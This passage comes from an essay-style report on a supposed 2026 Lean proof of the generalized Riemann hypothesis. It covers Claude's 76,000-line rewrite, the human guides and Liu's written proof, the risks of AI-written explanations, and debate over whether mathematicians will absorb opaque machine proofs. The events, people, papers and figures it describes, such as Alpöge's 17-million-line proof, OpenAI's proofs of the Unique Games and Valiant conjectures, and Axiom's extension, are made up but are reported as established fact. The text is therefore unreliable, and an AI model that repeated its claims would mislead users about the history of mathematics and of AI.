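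The product formula turns the chain into a bound on primes. Each prime gives a way of measuring the size of a number, in which multiples of high powers of that prime are small. For any non-zero number, these sizes and the ordinary size multiply to 1. For example, 12 has ordinary size 12, size 1/4 for the prime 2, size 1/3 for the prime 3, and size 1 for every other prime. So a non-zero number that is small for many primes must be large in the ordinary sense. Number theorists call the primes finite places and the ordinary size the infinite place.

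Much of the remaining machinery seems to keep this comparison valid. As in Apéry's proof, denominators could offset the gain from divisibility, so the proof has to limit them. It does so partly with Galois representations, which use matrices to describe the symmetries of number systems, and with bounds on related objects called Selmer groups.

The proof is unusually broad. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares it with the Lean proofs of four other theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem, by sorting the steps of each proof into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof is spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five. They are rough, since Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that the map came from automatic analysis of file names and labels. But they fit the number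 theorist Filippo Nuccio's description, which Torres cites from Quanta Magazine, of an argument that draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

People first tried to make the proof readable by shortening it. About two hundred volunteers began merging and deleting files in a shared copy of the archive. They had little to guide them, since only one of the roughly 175,000 original files contained any comments. In five or six days they cut the code by about a fifth.

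On 25 November Luke Sernau, an Anthropic researcher who had studied mathematics as an undergraduate, released a much shorter proof that he had made with colleagues and Claude. He posted it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as *lsernau/grh-lean*. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines of code and a readable edition of about 300,000, or 478,000 with comments and blank lines. The volunteers adopted the readable edition as their main version the same day. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) reports that an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores can build the new proof in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

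Sernau told readers he couldn't say much about the method. According to Jay, he expanded the definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications, and then repackaged it. This let him remove redundancy that the division into files had hidden. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, including one that replaced a section connected with Vandiver's conjecture, which concerns the class numbers of certain fields.

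The new proof went through the same kind of checks as the original. Rubinstein compiled all 794 modules of the compact edition and found the same three axioms. A comparison with the five original statements and then runs through six checkers took five hours and produced no errors. Sutherland checked both editions and reached the same conclusion.

Takamatsu and colleagues quote a sentence from the repository's introduction, "No mathematician has read it through", and note that no paper accompanies the code. Jay reports that, according to the introduction, Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave directions and suggestions.

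Jay also reports that a volunteer project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original proof. Most of the rest builds the tools that the argument needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Removing everything that the final theorems never used cut only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. If the 6.6% refers to lines, the final argument is about 1.1 million lines long, more than twice the length of the whole readable edition.

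Takamatsu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the volunteers' shortened version, in which the five theorems depend on 97.2% of the lines of definitions and proofs. Alpöge had bet that most of his code was unnecessary. He was right in that a much shorter proof exists, but deleting lines could not have produced it, because nearly every line supported something else.

The shorter proof is therefore a new text. Of its 26,018 definitions and theorems, only 47 match one in the volunteers' version by name or statement, and nine of those are the five theorems and the definitions needed to state them, so readers cannot use the shorter proof as a guide to the original. The shorter proof does have a clearer structure, though. A general library of 490 modules, none of which refers to the new argument, supports 303 modules written for this proof. Someone who knows the background theory can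 start with those 303.

Further shortening soon slowed. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, reports in the note *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026) that volunteers merged more than 2,000 further changes in the two days after the new edition appeared, but reduced the material on which the final theorem depends by only 1.5%. On 27 November, Takamatsu and colleagues counted 1,045 proposed changes waiting for review. They conclude that any further large reduction would need another rewriting.

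### Guides and a written proof

While still checking the code, Rubinstein began explaining it. On 21 November, a day after the release, he posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, written with Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The next day it had 265 pages.

The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, which Rubinstein calls the main inequality (M), and from two estimates about Dirichlet characters (the repeating patterns of coefficients in Dirichlet L-functions). It proves the two estimates from published theorems, for suitably chosen auxiliary primes. It reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language and marks each as unproved. Lean has already certified the theorem, so these hypotheses cast no doubt on it. They list what still needs to be explained in words.

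The second version also works through the simplest case in full, that of the lemniscate, a figure-of-eight curve whose arc length leads to the elliptic curve *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. The guide lists the published results on which the Lean proof relies. In *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a news item on the Czech technology site Root.cz, miho describes Rubinstein's fifteen-step summary and identifies the conflict between high divisibility and limited size as a central idea.

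Naskręcki's atlas is easier for a newcomer to start with. It links each component to the relevant Lean code and lists what programs have checked separately. Two independent kernels have confirmed that the bound on windows implies the Riemann hypothesis, with the bound left as an explicit assumption. A reader can therefore study the analytic half without first understanding the arithmetic half.

Longer accounts followed. According to miho, Naskręcki wrote one of 1,155 pages, and a project called rh-lean-roadmap released one of 1,687. Another, tamnd's *The Riemann Handbook*, presents a Lean version of the proof as ordinary mathematics. Jay had estimated that the compact code would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages by scaling down Alpöge's 250,000 pages, so if the estimate is about right, that is a coincidence.

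Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, goes furthest. The paper, which runs to more than 550 pages, follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics, without using any part of the Lean code. It has six parts:

1. The first chooses the primes and fields and sets up a family of automorphic forms.
2. The second estimates integrals to control the space that copies of this family span.
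3. The third uses theta lifts to limit, from above, the volume of the basic cell of a lattice.
4. The fourth bounds Selmer groups and proves congruences between Galois representations.
5. The fifth bounds a determinant from below.
6. The sixth turns the result into a bound on primes and deduces the theorem.

If the paper is correct, people have a complete proof that they can check without a computer. The paper appeared within five days of the shortened code, so nobody else had time to check it properly by early December. Liu aims mainly at completeness, and a 550-page proof is still some way from one that experts could reconstruct from a few ideas.

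Specialists had also begun to teach the argument. On 1 December Jack Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist who works on automorphic forms and Galois representations, lectured on it at the university. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the department's main lecture theatre.

### What people could account for by early December

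The parts of the proof had reached quite different stages by 4 December:

| Part of the argument | How far people had got |
|---|---|
| Zeros cannot lie to the left if none lie to the right | Textbook mathematics |
| The one-sided bound excludes zeros to the right | Explained, with a simpler version by Holtz |
| Divisibility and size together limit the prime sum | Experts could state the idea |
| The limit is as strong as *X*^(1/2 + 9ε) | One full written proof, by Liu, that others had yet to check |

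The last row contains nearly all the difficulty. Holtz deliberately leaves this estimate open, and in particular does not derive the bound on the contribution of the finite places. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses concern the same part of the proof. Experts could say from Stepanov's method that a chain of √*X* lifts should give an error of about √*X*. It was much harder to explain why the chain does give that error, without losing the gain to denominators or to cancellation in the determinant.

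Dehaye points to another gap, at the infinite place, where the condensed proof uses a positive number that it never computes. To certify the proof, it is enough to show that a suitable number exists, as Bombieri's proof does for its crucial function. But Dehaye thinks the normalization at infinity is missing something, and he disagreed with the convention that the Lean volunteers were about to adopt. This is one mathematician's view, and he had been working on a competing version of the argument.

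In this report's terms, the Riemann proof was certified and partly explained. Liu may have been the first to follow a complete version of it, but that depends on whether the paper is correct.

On 29 November Axiom announced the first extension of the proof, to the zeta functions of totally real and CM number fields. The numbers built from a root of *x*³ − 4*x* + 1, for example, form a totally real field because all three roots are real. CM fields include the imaginary quadratic fields from Gauss's problem. Alpöge had expected the method to extend in this direction. According to miho, an independent check confirmed that the new code compiles, but the code assumes three theorems from the literature as axioms, and people still had to confirm that the formal versions match the published ones. So mathematicians extended the method before anyone had fully explained it, the reverse of the order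 Tao described.

### Explanations written by AI

AI models wrote a large share of this explanatory work. Claude wrote the shortened proof and its documentation, and helped with Rubinstein's guide and Zador's map. The long accounts by Naskręcki and rh-lean-roadmap also relied heavily on AI, and according to miho nobody had fully reviewed them. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote Dunn Lab's illustrated introduction at the request of Casey Dunn, a researcher at Yale.

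This creates a risk that the original release did not have. Lean's kernel checks the code but not the English around it, so a guide can describe a certified step wrongly without any program detecting the error. Several projects try to reduce the risk by linking each claim to specific Lean code, but somebody still has to judge whether the code matches the claim, which is the first of Buzzard's four questions. Mathlib's vetted statement settled that question for the Riemann hypothesis itself, but a guide to the whole proof raises it for hundreds of intermediate results that no one has vetted.

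Names and labels can mislead. Takamatsu and colleagues compared 40 pairs of results that had the same short name in the volunteers' version and the rewritten one. Only two pairs stated the same result, and 18 were unrelated. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the original 175,187 modules, automatically assigns each module a field of mathematics. Its labels agree with a language model's reading about half the time, and the page warns readers to treat its summaries as a guide.

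AI-written explanations can still be useful. Alpöge and Furman, for example, checked and re-derived Claude's paper on the zeta zeros within two weeks. A guide that points to a few central ideas can save a specialist months even if it contains mistakes, because the specialist will find them while rebuilding the argument. For the same reason, guides that state what they leave unproved, like Rubinstein's, are more useful than longer ones that appear complete.

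The more serious worry is that machines may give people less reason to rebuild the proof. On 24 November Dehaye and his AI agents began building what he expected to be a much shorter reading of the proof. Anthropic's edition appeared the next day, and he wrote that the company "beat me to it". Jay quotes a commenter who was overtaken in the same way after completing about 70% of a shorter proof, in 35,000 lines, using a $100 subscription to a rival model. Dehaye published his work at once and thought he still had original ideas to offer. But people also learn how the old proof works by writing a shorter one, and they lose that benefit if they stop when a model finishes first.

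## Arguments for and against expecting opaque proofs to be absorbed

What happened to the proofs of Heegner, Apéry and de Branges suggests that mathematicians will also come to understand the opaque proofs of 2026. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Experts could not follow some important proofs when they first appeared.
2. People later explained many of those proofs, or found other proofs that they could explain.
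3. Machine proofs resemble those earlier proofs in the ways that made explanation possible.
4. So people will probably explain machine proofs too, and then teach them and build on them.

Nobody disputes the starting point, since Heegner's reviewers and Apéry's audience admitted they could not follow. The other steps are open to objections, and the conclusion leaves open how long explanation will take. On the day of Alpöge's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain, distil and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He expected this to take years, because people "move only at biological speeds". Such a delay would be normal, since Beukers needed nine years to explain Apéry's recurrence, and Birch thinks Heegner's method took about 21.

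### Forgotten failures

The historical record may overstate how often experts came to understand baffling proofs. If they explained ten out of a hundred such proofs and forgot the other ninety, a historian would later find ten successes and hardly any failures. Heegner's paper could easily have been forgotten too, because people reread it only after Stark had solved the same famous problem.

Mathematicians can also drift away from results they have accepted. William Thurston, an American geometer, describes a case from his own career in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Early on, he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, people were advising one another to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped working on it. He didn't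 think he had exhausted the subject, and blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and the lack of credit left for anyone else. By 1994 he thought that few mathematicians understood foliations as well as experts had twenty years earlier, a loss that outsiders would hardly know about if he had not described it.

The record is more balanced for famous theorems, because people remember the failures too. The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, for example, have lacked simple explanations for decades. The bias therefore matters less for the Riemann hypothesis than for OpenAI's 372 results of October, many of which interest only a few specialists. Past successes are weak evidence that anyone will explain those results.

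### When nobody had the idea first

In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof can be checked mechanically, without anyone understanding it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. De Toffoli and Duede argue that the two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. If so, someone knew the idea behind every human proof, however baffling it was to others. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was an early exception, and AI models now produce many more.

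Thurston's later work shows how much an author can add to a written proof. He had proved an important theorem about the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces, called Haken manifolds, using background that most topologists didn't have. He sent notes to about 1,200 people every couple of months and lectured to many groups. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts it was the reverse, and many parts would have taken everyone there more than an hour. He concluded that people needed to learn his ways of thinking more than his proof.

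Tao made a similar point in the essay based on his July lecture. Authors help readers by describing their insights and false starts. Even without meaning to, they leave signs of difficulty in the text, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers. AI-written proofs often lack these signs because they present routine and difficult steps in the same polished way. Readers also learn little about how an AI tool found a proof, especially when a company keeps the model's workings secret.

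The Riemann proof does have a human author. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post from the day of the release, Tao ranked three new results, all partly Alpöge's work, by how well people had digested them. First came a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids, then a Navier–Stokes proof with a clear strategy that still needed proper writing up, and last the Riemann proof. Tao expected digesting it to take some time but noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help. Alpöge can explain the direction he chose but, by his own account, not everything Claude did afterwards.

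Readers can sometimes understand a proof without the author's help. Heegner died before anyone had read his paper carefully, and Birch worked out what it meant with the help of Weber's old textbook. Records of how a proof was found can also partly replace an author's memory. Anthropic published the transcript in which a copy of Claude found the first version of its theorem on the zeta zeros, including the false starts. Companies could do the same for other proofs, so this disadvantage of machine proofs depends partly on what they choose to release.

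### Proofs with no short idea

An opaque proof might contain nothing a person could grasp as a whole. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts proofs that are "not merely unread but unreadable", because their structure is too alien, their cases too numerous, or their parts too interdependent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes the narrower claim that if a proof works only because a machine can examine far more cases than people can, it may establish a fact while giving little insight into why it is true. The proof of the four-colour theorem fits that description fairly well.

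Machine proofs seem to differ from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that AI and human proofs rely on. By this measure, proofs from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs, and this held across different models. AI proofs tended to build up from basic tools where people would cite a later, more established theorem. AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge when a proposition had a complicated proof.

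This style makes proofs longer and harder to recognize, but it doesn't mean they lack ideas. If a proof spends twenty pages deriving a special case of a standard theorem, a specialist who notices this can replace those pages with one citation. De Branges's readers in Leningrad did something similar when they rewrote his argument in terms they already knew.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* also discusses a test that bears on how alien machine proofs will be, named after AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself without human games. A prover is given no outside data or theory, only a conjecture of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as he stated it, and is asked whether it is true. Deligne proved this conjecture in the 1970s using a large body of theory. The test's proposer expects provers to fail, and to be better at extending theories people have already built, as the chess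 program Stockfish extended human chess theory. If so, machine proofs will mostly use concepts that some people already understand. The Riemann proof fits this, since theta lifts, Galois representations and Selmer groups are all human inventions, but it combines so many such concepts that few people know them all.

Reactions to OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also released in October, were less reassuring. The conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, concerns problems such as dividing the dots of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A standard method always finds a division at least about 88% as good as the best one. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient way to do it would also give efficient solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.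 On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without AI help. It uses a new code, a redundant way of writing information so that errors show up, and she called it "some alien craziness".

Moshkovitz also suspected that there might be another proof, using a code she considered natural. People have often explained a theorem by finding another proof. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's original proof, while Évariste Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Abel had proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Galois's theory also shows which equations can be solved this way. For example,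 *x*⁵ − 2 = 0 can, but *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0 can't. Thurston conjectured a geometric description of all three-dimensional spaces, but doubted that anyone would prove it by extending his own partial proof. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003 by a quite different method.

Certifying a theorem doesn't guarantee that people can find a better proof. Graph theorists have known for fifty years that four colours are enough for any planar map, but every known proof still relies on a computer.

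### More proofs than readers

Heegner's and Apéry's readers faced only a few baffling proofs at a time. Tao says mathematics is now moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", and he expects AI systems to produce proofs faster than people can check them, write them up readably, referee them or work them into the standard theory. The online database of Erdős's problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of these, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the argument, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to.

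Within three days, the Riemann proof was competing for attention with proofs of another famous conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and that OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture, made by Leslie Valiant in the late 1970s, is about the permanent of a square table, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus signs. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant of a large table can be computed quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Both companies proved this, but Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations is higher, so specialists now have two arguments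 to study.

Formal proofs have some advantages for readers who are short of time. A reader can list everything a step depends on, delete a lemma to see what stops compiling, or replace a difficult part with an assumption and study the rest. Nobody could do that with Heegner's paper. McBurnett describes a 73-page account of the Riemann proof, made by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University with Claude, that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. He also reports that about ninety people and their coding agents put Masullo's 940-page draft into Lean in ten days. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. No journal could have refereed the draft so thoroughly in that time.

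AI models can also help people read informal proofs. When Moshkovitz couldn't find out what a key part of the Unique Games proof was supposed to guarantee, she asked GPT-6 Astra. It gave her a reasonable statement of the guarantee by combining claims from throughout the paper.

But a model's explanation may not match the proof that the checker accepted. Torres summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. So a reader who mastered the written proof would have learned an argument that Lean hadn't checked. Tao also finds that AI-written mathematics often gives trivial steps a lot of space and the new ones little.

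AI help should shorten the work of understanding proofs that people have chosen to study, but it won't lead them to study every proof. The backlog of proofs that nobody has yet understood is a much bigger problem for results that few people care about than for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Less credit for explaining a theorem

A certificate helps readers by assuring them, before they start, that there is a valid argument to find. Experts who spent weeks on Mochizuki's papers risked studying a wrong proof, and many declined to read de Branges's work on the Riemann hypothesis because of the same risk.

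People may get less credit for explaining a theorem that a machine has already proved. Thurston wrote that mathematicians want personal understanding but also need "theorem-credits" in a system that rewards theorems. This is why he approached three-dimensional spaces differently from foliations. He concentrated on explaining the background and was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove, so that others could find their own proofs and build careers on them. By 1994 the study of three-dimensional spaces was thriving.

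By this standard, Alpöge's release looks more like the foliation papers, because it settled the main theorem at once and explained very little. So far, dozens of people have rushed to work on it, whereas the foliation papers led mathematicians to leave the field. But they took a couple of years to leave, so two weeks of enthusiasm is not much evidence either way.

Funding could matter as much as credit. *The Wandering Must Continue* warns that administrators may conclude "human comprehension no longer needs to be paid for" because machines can generate and check proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives a small example of what happens without academic rewards. He thought of his best theorem on the morning of his last invited conference talk and mentioned it informally on the final slide. The proof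 seemed obvious to him, but he never wrote it down.

Several people want to change what mathematicians are rewarded for. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have for proving an open problem. Grant Sanderson makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, so he has long experience of explanation but also an interest in its status. Tao wants less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing and working results into standard theory. McBurnett quotes Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who compare theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it stops working as money, and they think explanation and teaching should then earn recognition. Etingof discloses that he has consulted part-time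 for Anthropic since July but says his views are older than that.

Hiring committees have not yet adopted these proposals widely enough to settle the matter. If they don't, explaining a famous theorem will probably still bring recognition, but explaining an obscure one may bring almost none.

### Three different questions

People who disagree about whether anyone will understand the Riemann proof may be answering different questions. Some may be asking whether any individuals will understand it, others whether the profession will, and others whether mathematicians need to understand it to know that the theorem is true.

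Buzzard gave a useful test of individual understanding when he told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. For instance, he knows without calculating that 131 × 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. Some number theorists will probably be able to regenerate the Riemann proof from its ideas within a few years, because it uses known theories and its last part already has a short explanation.

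Checking a proof in pieces would not meet Buzzard's test. Before the 2026 proof existed, a participant in an online forum discussion about a hypothetical million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed on a friend's suggestion to cut it into a thousand segments and send each to a different expert. The participant guessed that this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the software alone. But it would not give the understanding a mathematician needs to tell a harmless misprint from a serious one. At a thousand lines each, Alpöge's original would need 17,000 readers and Sernau's readable edition about 300. Even if they all checked their segments perfectly, there might be no one among them who could explain why the theorem holds.

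For the profession to absorb a proof, more than a few experts must understand it. Thurston thought that mathematical knowledge lives mainly in people's minds and their contact with one another, and that a theorem is wasted if nobody else learns it. Within a subfield, one person can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, but people outside it may not know the basic concepts. This is especially difficult for the Riemann proof because it draws on so many subfields. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as "incomplete", even if programs have verified it.

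Thurston's essay is popular, but not all mathematicians share its view. He wrote it in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized him for announcing his theorem about Haken manifolds without a complete published proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget he was defending his own work. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, praised his essay but thought he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, compare his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital tools and describe mathematical practice very differently.

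Knowing that the theorem is true requires much less than either kind of understanding. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the Riemann proof before anyone understood it, if the code checked out, and they did. Even Thurston allowed that people sometimes want a result only so that they can quote it. De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should, in principle, let a person check a theorem without relying on anyone's word. A person can check 17 million lines only by running a program. But anyone with a large enough computer can run several checkers, which is more checking than most mathematicians do for the theorems they cite.

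Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) observes that philosophers have often treated justification as the main question about mathematics, and argues that what we ultimately want from mathematics is understanding. Anyone can now cite the Riemann hypothesis in a proof without understanding why it holds, but inventing new methods from the ideas behind it requires knowing those ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson says that if mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them. He calls this a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI models do the understanding and applying as well. Yu fears that mathematics could then become an "extraterrestrial artifact", correct and useful to machines but inaccessible to people. Axiom has already extended the Riemann proof without waiting for an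 explanation.
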